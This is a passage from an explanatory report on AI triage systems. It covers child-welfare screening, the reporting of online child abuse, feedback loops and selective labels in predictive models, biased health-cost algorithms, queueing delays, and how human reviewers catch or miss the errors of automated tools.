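Whether the county made fewer mistakes matters more than the size of the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as a miss if the county closed it and then removed a child within six months. One of their measures of a false alarm was an investigation that confirmed none of the allegations. These are the shares of all reports:

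| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

False alarms and misses both became less common for Black and white children. False alarms rose over the same period among the abuse reports that the tool doesn't affect, so a general trend is less likely to explain the improvement. But Black children still experienced more of both errors, and misses fell by 11% for them, half as much as for white children. The count of misses leaves out any child whose abuse never came to light.

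Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution. The Stanford evaluation was less favourable, finding only modest gains in accuracy, a slight fall in the number of reports that screeners correctly closed, and no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. Neither evaluation supports the fear that Black families fared worse with the tool than when screeners decided without it.

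As of late 2026, the county says on its website that it uses the tool. It also helps other places decide whether to adopt a similar tool, though Oregon dropped its own in 2022.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on such tools comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial run in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they chose about 30%. The trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. After hearing the allegation, the team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for children in one group but not the other.

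The same developers had led the work on this tool, which also predicted removal. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal within two years, and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%. But no score triggered a default, and workers could ignore the score.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, so they didn't have to judge the tool by the removals it predicts. There were about 13 injury-related admissions per 100 children with the tool and about 17 without it, a reduction of 21%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is about a ninth of the difference between children whom the county removed from home and children it didn't.

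These results aren't certain. If the tool did nothing, a difference in injuries this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and a difference in the index this large just under 5% of the time. The most dramatic result, a 60% drop in the number of children in the worst 1% for harm, came from a comparison that Grimon and Mills hadn't planned.

Workers with the tool didn't investigate more cases overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills argue that the score summed up a family's history, which workers would otherwise have spent time piecing together, and so left them more time to think about the new allegation. The teams' notes support this. When teams had the tool, they paid more attention in their discussions to matters the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had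 changed recently. The gains were also concentrated in complicated cases.

Another reason not to investigate by score alone is that the county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, and another visit may not help those families much. A high score means that removal is likely, but it doesn't measure whether an investigation would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool alone would have, and better than they would have if forced to investigate every child above a certain score. This raises some doubt about Allegheny's high-risk default, although Allegheny's screeners work differently and its racial gap shrank most where the default applies.

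The trial's results on fairness are encouraging, but it was too small to be conclusive. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all shrank by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a software problem. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in that comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

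### Twenty-one million tips

Screeners in Allegheny and Colorado get reports from people, but most tips about online child sexual abuse come from software. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which tries to work out where the people involved are and passes reports to police in the US and abroad. Platforms often detect images by *hash matching*, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.

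NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, of which the public sent about 170,000. More than 2 million concerned the US. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 as urgent, or one in 400. It labelled more than 4.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total, "informational" because the platform gave too little detail or the image was viral and had already been reported many times. The exact share is unclear because NCMEC's counts of informational reports and referrals add up to more than 21.3 million. More than a tenth of the platforms' reports lacked the information needed to tell where the offence took place.

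This is over-triage on an enormous scale. Almost every report arrives marked as a possible crime against a child, so the mark does little to help police decide which one to open first. In 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people, concluded that this difficulty in prioritizing was a bigger problem than the number of reports. An officer might have two reports that each describe a person uploading one image, with nothing in them to show that one will lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader is abusing.

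Automation made this worse, though the platforms may not have intended it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform has already viewed it. If a platform sends hash matches without a person looking at them, it saves its staff some time and distress, but an officer may then need a warrant to open a file that turns out to be a meme. At the time, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so some evidence had disappeared before police asked for it.

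The most extreme example came in 2025, when Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC more than a million reports. NCMEC told a Senate inquiry that "zero" were actionable, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Stanford CIS explains that Amazon had scanned data it collected for training AI models and found matches to known images of real victims. People had assumed that the surge involved AI-generated images. Amazon says in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on. It also admits to over-reporting to avoid missing anything, according to NewsX.

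That policy is easy to understand from Amazon's side, because a platform that fails to report known material breaks the law, while one more useless report takes up somebody else's time. Extra reports can delay other cases considerably. In the running example, at a load of 0.95, removing one case in twenty would cut the average wait from 190 minutes to 93. Amazon's reports probably did less damage than you would expect from their number, because investigators could recognise them and set them aside together. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains that the informational label exists for this purpose. A vague report that might lead to a child takes up much more of an officer's time.

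Doing without automated detection would be far worse. The tip line would lose most of its reports, including many that lead police to children in danger, and no platform could have people check every upload. The people Stanford interviewed, including police, called the system enormously valuable. NCMEC also uses its own hash matching to spare its staff from viewing many of the duplicates it receives. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that platforms sent in 2025 were unique.

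Improving reports therefore seems more promising than reducing their number. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together sent more than 17 million reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*. Meta alone had sent nearly 11 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. NCMEC later told Grassley, in a letter the committee quotes, that all the companies had significantly improved their reporting and that police were receiving more reports they could act on. NCMEC had already seen improvements from Amazon in the first months of the year. Adding a location or a suspect's account details takes a platform some engineering time, but it gives police a reason to open that report before others.

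## How can a triage system make its own mistakes worse?

Police learn almost nothing about the tips they don't open, so software later trained on their results to choose which tips to open next will learn only from the opened ones. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data or workload it faces later. Loops can also form when a model learns from records of unequal care, or when slow service creates extra work.

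### Learning only from cases somebody looked into

The *selective labels* problem is that a case's true urgency becomes known only if somebody looks into it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases them. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, though medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias.

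Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because judges know things that aren't recorded. Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only when something in court reassures them. A model trained on released defendants will then underestimate the risk from detained defendants with similar records.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found an example in real emergency patients. They trained three AI models on data from 2,437 visits in which patients had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models used an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. At 65,854 other visits, patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, so the researchers checked whether those patients died or had another major cardiac event within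 30 days.

Among tested patients, the three models ranked a patient with a bad outcome above one without it 74–77% of the time. Among untested patients, they did so only 38–48% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A hospital that checked the models only on tested patients would have missed this failure.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. In the normal group, 50 have heart disease that the ECG can't show. Doctors test 40 of those 50 because of their symptoms, along with 40 healthy patients. In the abnormal group, 100 have heart disease, and doctors test 80 of them along with 320 healthy patients. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs are ill, compared with a fifth of those with abnormal ECGs, so a model trained on these patients learns that a normal ECG signals higher risk. But among untested patients,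 those with abnormal ECGs are about three times as likely to be ill.

The disease a model is trained to detect matters too. A model trained on blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, ranked untested patients sensibly, but one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, ranked them backwards. The rate of cardiac events fell from 34.3% in the tenth of patients it scored lowest to 5.7% in the tenth it scored highest. The outcome measure is imperfect, since patients can have a cardiac event for other reasons, but random error alone wouldn't reverse the ranking.

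### How one area can end up with all the attention

The heart models learned the wrong pattern once, but in a feedback loop, a model's output also determines which cases it learns from next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

In one model, a police officer can visit one of two areas each day and chooses by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn holds a red ball for every crime found in area A and a black ball for every crime found in area B. The officer puts the ball back after each draw, and adds another of the same colour if they find a crime in the area they visit. The same model could describe a benefits office deciding which of two kinds of claim to investigate.

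If both areas have the same crime rate, visits should be split evenly. But if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, area A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, because early luck determines where the officer looks next. If the rates differ at all, as with the 10% and 11% in Ensign and colleagues' example, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every visit.

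That result can take a very long time to appear. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, the 11% area takes about 290,000 visits, or nearly 800 years, to have twice as many balls as the other. If the system gradually discards old data, so that each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the same shift takes about two years.

Ensign and colleagues used that rate of forgetting in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the region with the most recorded incidents with two others. The last column gives the result their formula implies when residents' reports count as much as crimes that officers find:

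| Busiest region compared with | Its true share of crime | Its share of police, using officers' finds only | Its share of police, adding residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest region | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| A random region | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Independent reports therefore remove most of the error in this example. A service that gets many of its cases from callers has some protection against a runaway loop if people in different areas are equally likely to call.

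The researchers also propose a correction: giving each find less weight the more likely the visit was. Suppose an officer makes 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The raw counts are 90 and 10. If the software keeps each find from A with a probability of 10% and each find from B with a probability of 90%, about nine remain from each area, which correctly shows equal rates. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing tool, the corrected predictions centred on the right ratio but remained noisy.

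The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, that the service knows how likely each visit was, and that every area has some chance of a visit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the last assumption is rarely realistic, because people never look into some kinds of case. If a triage tool closes all cases below a threshold, there are no finds among them to reweight, which is one reason to review some low-scoring cases at random.

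The chance of a visit can also be hard to know. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting patients based on their ECGs didn't fix the reversed ranking. Reweighting worked when it used the true probability of testing, which also depended on clinical signs unavailable to the model.

### The visa tool and its list of suspect nationalities

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. Computer Weekly (2020) reports that the tool rated each application red, yellow or green, and that the department admitted keeping a list of higher-risk countries but wouldn't name them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory and irrational.

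The group argued that the tool created a feedback loop. According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers represented the group, applicants with suspect nationalities were more likely to be refused, and the department then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping those nationalities on the list. The group also argued that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias in officials.

This loop would be worse than the one in the urn model, because a discovered crime is real, while a refusal is an official's judgment that the rating may have influenced. Suppose that applicants from two countries are equally deserving, and officials refuse 10% after an ordinary check and 20% after a close one. If the department lists any country with a refusal rate above 15% for close checks, a country listed by mistake will stay on the list, while an identical country off the list will stay off. Ensign's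 correction wouldn't help, because officials decide every application and the error is in their decisions.

The Home Office suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. It did not concede the claim, but it promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. No court tested the evidence for the loop, so the mechanism is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown.

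The department has since used other triage tools in immigration. One sorts couples who plan to marry into "pass" and "fail", and those who fail face an investigation into whether the marriage is a sham. According to an official equality assessment quoted by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021), the process uses nationality, but nationality alone doesn't decide the result. Public Law Project, a legal charity that has challenged the tool, reports a tribunal's view that "there will be some indirect discrimination".

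Another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the UK data regulator about IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). These tools could form the same loop if past decisions influence later ratings. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the regulator had earlier allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of its documents on IPIC.

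### Predicting spending instead of illness

Looking into every case isn't enough if the records reflect unequal care. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

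*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had worse access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

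The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The models that Obermeyer and colleagues then trained fell short of this simulated ideal. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted costs and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

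Doctors could also enrol patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried having the model predict a mixture of health and cost instead, without changing the rest of its design. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

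Later work found that removing information can also help. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict costs, using an artificial version of the same data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all the available information, and the other excluded past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size tested, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps a model predict future spending, but it can make the score a worse measure of medical need.

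The 2019 study measured a large bias, but it didn't test whether the gap grew from year to year. It could have grown, because a patient who misses out on extra care may generate fewer bills, get a lower score the next year and miss out again. But untreated illness can also end in an expensive emergency, which would raise the score. The programme itself tends to increase spending on primary care while preventing some emergencies, so it isn't obvious whether any feedback loop would widen or narrow the gap.

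### When waiting creates more work

A triage system that never learns can still create a feedback loop, because delay can add work to the queue. In the one-reviewer queue with 10-minute cases and a load of 0.8, the average wait is 40 minutes. If 10% of handled cases return, each original case needs 1.11 visits on average, which raises the load to 0.89 and doubles the average wait per visit to 80 minutes.

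Now suppose that people are more likely to return the longer they waited, perhaps because their condition got worse. If every 10 minutes of waiting adds one percentage point to the share who return, the average wait settles at 55 minutes. If it adds 1.25 points, the average wait settles at 80 minutes. If it adds more than 1.25 points, the queue grows without limit, even though the original work would fill only 80% of the reviewer's time.

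Even in the one-point version, if a bad day pushes the average wait above about 145 minutes, returns arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them. The growing backlog lengthens waits, which leads to more returns. In reality some people would give up before that happened, but the example shows how a temporary surge can leave a lasting backlog.

Sorting can weaken or strengthen this loop. If urgent cases deteriorate fastest, a triage system prevents the most extra work by moving them forward and creates the most by missing them. Cases that deteriorate can also take longer to handle. If delay causes one case in ten to need 20 minutes instead of 10, the load rises from 0.8 to 0.88 and the average wait from 40 minutes to 87, even if nobody returns.

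**Repeat calls** take up a dispatcher's time without adding a new emergency, but some, like Pamela Hogan's in Seattle, are a reason to triage the case again.

When people **abandon** the queue, everyone behind them waits less. A manager may see the average wait fall for those who stayed, even though the people who left got no help. If the service never finds out what happened to them, they are missing from its training data too.

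**Exaggeration** can spread as callers learn which answers get them flagged. The earlier queue had a load of 0.9 and an AI with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Suppose a fifth of the non-urgent callers the AI would have left unflagged exaggerate successfully. The share of callers flagged rises from 17% to 33%. The average wait rises from 30 to 36 minutes for urgent cases, and from 106 to 128 minutes for honest callers at the back of the queue. The longer wait gives those callers more reason to exaggerate next time. Staff can cause the same problem by marking routine requests as urgent.

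These calculations show how strong each effect must be to matter, but not how strong it is in any real service. Measuring that would require following people who return or leave, and comparing those who waited longer with similar people who waited less.

### Need that never joins the queue

New York's parks department inspects trees sooner when residents have reported them more often, and a dangerous tree keeps attracting reports while it waits. These repeat reports help the department correct a mistaken low priority, but they help most in places where people report readily.

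Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used those duplicates to distinguish neighbourhoods with few damaged trees from those where residents don't report them. Once somebody reports a tree, the city knows it is damaged, so the rate of further reports about it shows how readily people there report.

Suppose 100 damaged trees each stay unrepaired for 10 days after the first report, and people send 200 more reports about them. That is 0.2 reports per tree per day. If people report at a steady rate, the first report must have taken about five days to arrive. The real method also accounts for the type of problem, its risk and its location.

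The researchers applied it to tree reports in New York from 2017 to 2020. For a typical hazardous tree in poor condition, the first report took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, even for similar problems. Reporting was faster in denser, richer and whiter areas, and in those with more college graduates. Some of these patterns differed in Chicago, so a correction developed in one city may not suit another.

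Delays within the department added to the gap. The city resolved the highest-risk cases within 2 days of the problem beginning in Manhattan, and within 14 days in Queens. Perfectly fair sorting of the reports would not have equalised those times, because the department can't prioritise a tree that nobody has reported. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking cases by when the problem probably began and sending inspectors to areas that report slowly.

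This matters for the policing model too, where residents' reports protected against a runaway loop only because they matched the true crime rate. If some areas under-report, the reports add their own bias. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) shows how a correction might affect flood inspections. When the model allowed reporting rates to differ between areas, a hypothetical plan to inspect 100 areas with no reports matched the population more closely by race and education.

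### Do runaway loops happen outside simulations?

The evidence that records are skewed is much stronger than the evidence that the skew grows. The hospital costs, tree reports and heart patients are real cases, but the evidence for the policing loop comes from proofs and simulations. Even in their influential 2016 study of Oakland, Kristian Lum and William Isaac modelled what would happen if police there followed PredPol's predictions.

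Some field evidence suggests that triage systems don't always make their own mistakes worse. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the county introduced its screening tool. In Amsterdam, the retrained welfare model became biased in the opposite direction instead of repeating its first bias. Neither case is a clean test, because a learning loop requires a service to keep updating the model with results that the model influenced. A tool trained once on old data can't amplify its mistakes through such a loop, though it can keep repeating them.

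Critics of the simulations are therefore right to ask how often a model is updated, how much of its new data comes from its own choices, and how often staff depart from its advice. But a lack of documented runaway loops is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a service caught in one would keep collecting data that agreed with its model. The heart researchers found their reversed rankings only because they had outcomes for untested patients.

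## Can the people working the queue catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers catch the AI's false alarms far more easily than its misses. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, 90 of every 1,000 cases are false alarms. A reviewer opens each of them after about 11 minutes, sees the mistake and can set the case aside. The AI also misses 20 urgent cases, which wait 106 minutes on average among the 830 unflagged ones. A reviewer can't recognise a miss until the case reaches the front of the queue, when the delay has already caused harm. If the AI diverted the case, a reviewer may never open it.

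This also gives staff a skewed impression of the tool. They deal with false alarms all day and see few misses, so they will tend to think it flags too much. If they persuade a manager to raise the threshold, the tool will miss more of the urgent cases, while staff will see fewer false alarms.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool sent some data to the model incorrectly, so call screeners sometimes saw the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, which showed how staff respond when a tool gives them wrong information.

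The screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have picked the right reports to investigate. When they investigated the under-scored reports, more than half of the families went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

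They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for "mandatory" investigation, and still investigated 57% of those marked only because of the fault.

The screeners were better at catching under-triage than over-triage, the opposite of what happens in a sorted queue. This is probably because a screener handled every report, whatever its score, before anyone could close it. Under-triage is hard to catch when nobody looks at low-scoring cases.

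This mistake was also fairly easy to catch. Much of the fault came from database queries that wrongly returned zeros, and screeners could look up the real history in the county's records. They had learned the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the displayed scores were close to correct. Screeners would have less to notice if a model produced a wrong score from correct records.

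Correcting individual cases didn't get the software fixed. The fault lasted more than two years, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022).

### Did screeners make the tool fairer?

A team at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Minnesota asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the tool had made the decisions by itself. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. These are the shares of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated:

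| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers mainly compare the second and third rows, where screeners reduce the tool's gap by 10.8 points. This comparison slightly favors the screeners, because the tool selects 58% of all children for investigation in the third row, while the screeners selected about 47%. But the tool's gap is also larger than the screeners' in the last row, where it selects only 26%. So the conclusion that the tool alone would have been more unequal doesn't seem to depend on the threshold.

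Screeners who talked to the researchers weren't surprised. They thought the tool scored families too high for having long public records, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by one of the study's co-authors. Few were deliberately trying to reduce racial gaps. Most said they read the records for what they showed about the family's current situation, and one said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

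The county didn't dispute the figures but called the scenario hypothetical because it would never let the tool decide alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues also call the exercise "purely theoretical". They think the right comparison is with screeners who have no tool. Over a longer period, they found that the gap narrowed after the county introduced the tool, though the first two rows of the table show only a slight narrowing. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) also found smaller racial differences, but attributes them to the tool together with the other policy changes that accompanied it.

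These findings are compatible because a tool can be more unequal than the people who use it and still help them decide more evenly, for instance by moderating the decisions of the screeners with the largest gaps. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that gaps varied less between screeners after the tool was introduced. The Carnegie Mellon study is still relevant to any agency considering removing the screeners.

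Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data favour either the tool or the screeners on accuracy. They had concluded that the tool was more accurate, since in the original data the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and screeners using it for 46.5%. They withdrew that conclusion because, with the corrected data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%.

### When reviewers follow bad advice

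*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

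| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The rate in a clinic could be quite different, because the suggestions were invented and the radiologists knew no patient depended on their answers.

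*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model also showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, notes that correct alerts help junior doctors most and that wrong ones may harm them most. Taking the AI away from junior staff would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

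Allegheny's screeners probably did so much better than these radiologists because they knew things that the score left out or got wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, while the radiologists were judging the same image that the AI had supposedly judged. Grimon and Mills think workers in the Colorado trial also used their tool well partly because they had information of their own. They also found that the tool improved fairness more in larger teams, where there are more people to object.

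A triage nurse who can see and question the patient is closer to the screener's position, while a dispatcher who reads an AI summary instead of listening to the call is closer to the radiologist's. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. If so, reviewers will check the AI least when the queue is longest, which is also when a missed case waits longest.

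Staff can also ignore warnings that are correct. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many false ones. It may partly explain why Copenhagen's dispatchers gained so little from cardiac-arrest alerts, most of which were wrong. A lower alert threshold flags more urgent cases, but some of that gain is lost if staff start dismissing the flags.

### What a second look costs

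Checking unflagged cases can catch the ones the AI missed, but it uses the same scarce time as everything else. Each extra minute delays everyone already waiting, and everyone who arrives before the reviewer next catches up, by a minute. In the running example, about 8 cases are waiting at any moment and another 81 arrive before the backlog clears, so one minute of checking adds about 89 minutes to other people's waits. The added wait is only 19 minutes at a load of 0.8, but more than six hours at 0.95.

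About one in 42 unflagged cases is urgent. If each check takes a minute and never fails, finding one missed case takes about 42 minutes and adds about 3,700 minutes to other people's combined waiting time. The urgent case is seen about 96 minutes sooner. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a minute's delay harms an urgent case at least roughly 39 times as much as it harms the average person in the queue. That may well be true of a stroke, but it probably isn't true of most benefit claims.

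These figures are for occasional checks. If the reviewer checked every unflagged case, the load would rise from 0.9 to about 0.97, and each further minute of work would add much more to waiting times. At a starting load of 0.95, checking every unflagged case would push the load above 1, and the queue would grow without limit.

Checking only the doubtful cases takes less work. In the earlier example with a middle priority class, 285 of the 830 unflagged cases were doubtful, and they included 15 of the 20 missed urgent cases, so finding one takes 19 checks instead of 42. But serving the doubtful cases ahead of the other unflagged ones takes none of the reviewer's time, and it cut the average urgent wait from 29.8 minutes to 18.8, so a service should probably try that first.

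### When the queue of "negatives" should go first

Sometimes staff have to read every case anyway and only need to decide which queue to start with. Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, model a radiology department where AI sorts scans into queues of suspected positives and suspected negatives. Several radiologists read both queues and correct the AI's mistakes, and some patients leave if they wait too long.

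The rule gives each queue an index and puts the queue with the higher index first. One part of the index is a version of the cμ rule, which multiplies the harm done by waiting by the speed of reading, then divides by the rate at which patients give up. The other part is the value of finding mistakes, which is the share of the queue that the AI got wrong, times the benefit of correcting one mistake, times the speed at which radiologists can correct them.

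In one of their examples, 15% of patients have an infectious disease, the AI's specificity is 90%, and correcting a missed case is worth 15 times as much as correcting a false alarm. If the AI's sensitivity is also 90%, only about 2% of the suspected negatives have the disease. The index is about 32 for the suspected positives and 24 for the suspected negatives, so the positives go first. By this formula, the negatives should go first only if sensitivity is below about 26%. Even when a miss matters much more than a false alarm, a reasonably good AI leaves too few misses among the suspected negatives to justify reviewing them first.

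The model also includes *anchoring*, which here means that radiologists take longer to correct the AI than to agree with it. When a correction takes 2.2 times as long, the disadvantages of AI triage in the model can outweigh the benefits, and Cai and Zychlinski suggest that a department might then do better without it. This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because the model counts each corrected AI mistake as a benefit to the department, so a more accurate AI can get a worse result by leaving less to correct. The model also assumes that radiologists catch every mistake, which the mammography experiment gives good reason to doubt.

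### When a busy system should ask a person

Online platforms get too many posts for people to read them all. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies which posts an AI should send to human reviewers.

The usual method has two fixed thresholds. The AI keeps posts that score below the lower one, removes those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a person. But the posts closest to the borderline aren't always the ones where a person can help most. Suppose one post has an even chance of doing 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good per hour. Whether the AI keeps or removes it, the expected loss is 0.5 units an hour. Another post has a 10% chance of being a threat that does 30 units of harm an hour, and otherwise does 1 unit of good. The AI should remove it,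 because keeping it would do an average of 3 units of harm an hour, while removing it loses an average of 0.9 units of good. A human decision can prevent more loss on the second post, even though the AI's choice there is clearer.

Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss this avoids is greater than the delay it causes, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. Suppose people view two posts for 10 hours each, and review is worth 5 units for the first and 9 for the second. If each waiting post counts as one unit of delay, both would go to a reviewer when three similar posts are waiting, but only the second would when seven are waiting. A fixed threshold can't adjust to the queue, so it sends too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they have time to spare.

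The rule also deals with selective labels. When the AI is too unsure about a type of post, it can send one to the front of the review queue just to learn from it. Only one such post can be waiting at a time, which limits the delay to other posts.

Lykouris and Weng prove that, when the AI knows how harmful each type of post tends to be, no rule can do substantially better than theirs as posts stay in view for longer. Like Cai and Zychlinski, they assume that reviewers are always right. Their rule would be uncomfortable in an emergency service because it relies less on human judgment as the queue gets longer. That is efficient if the number of reviewers is fixed, but a manager should treat it as a reason to call in more staff.

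### Reaching the cases nobody has opened

Re-triage gives a missed case another chance if it uses new information. Running the same model on the same answers will usually produce the same mistake, so a nurse has to take fresh vital signs or ask how the patient feels now. If waits at the back of the queue in the running example are roughly exponential, a reassessment after 30 minutes would reach about three quarters of the missed cases before a reviewer got to them anyway, compared with only a third after two hours. But a shorter interval means more checks, and each takes as much staff time as any other second look.

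Re-triaging people whenever they make contact takes much less extra time, because the service is already on the call, and the caller may have news. When Pamela Hogan told a Seattle dispatcher about her heart failure, asking a few more questions would have added perhaps a minute to the call. Under Fort Worth's rule, repeated calls triggered an upgraded response even if the dispatcher didn't notice that something had changed.

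That only works if waiting people can get in touch. A direct number or a text message asking whether symptoms have changed would bring in information the AI lacked. But some people report problems much more readily than others, as New York's tree reports show, and some will exaggerate. A patient who is confused or unconscious can't report anything. So services also need scheduled checks, at least for people they haven't heard from.

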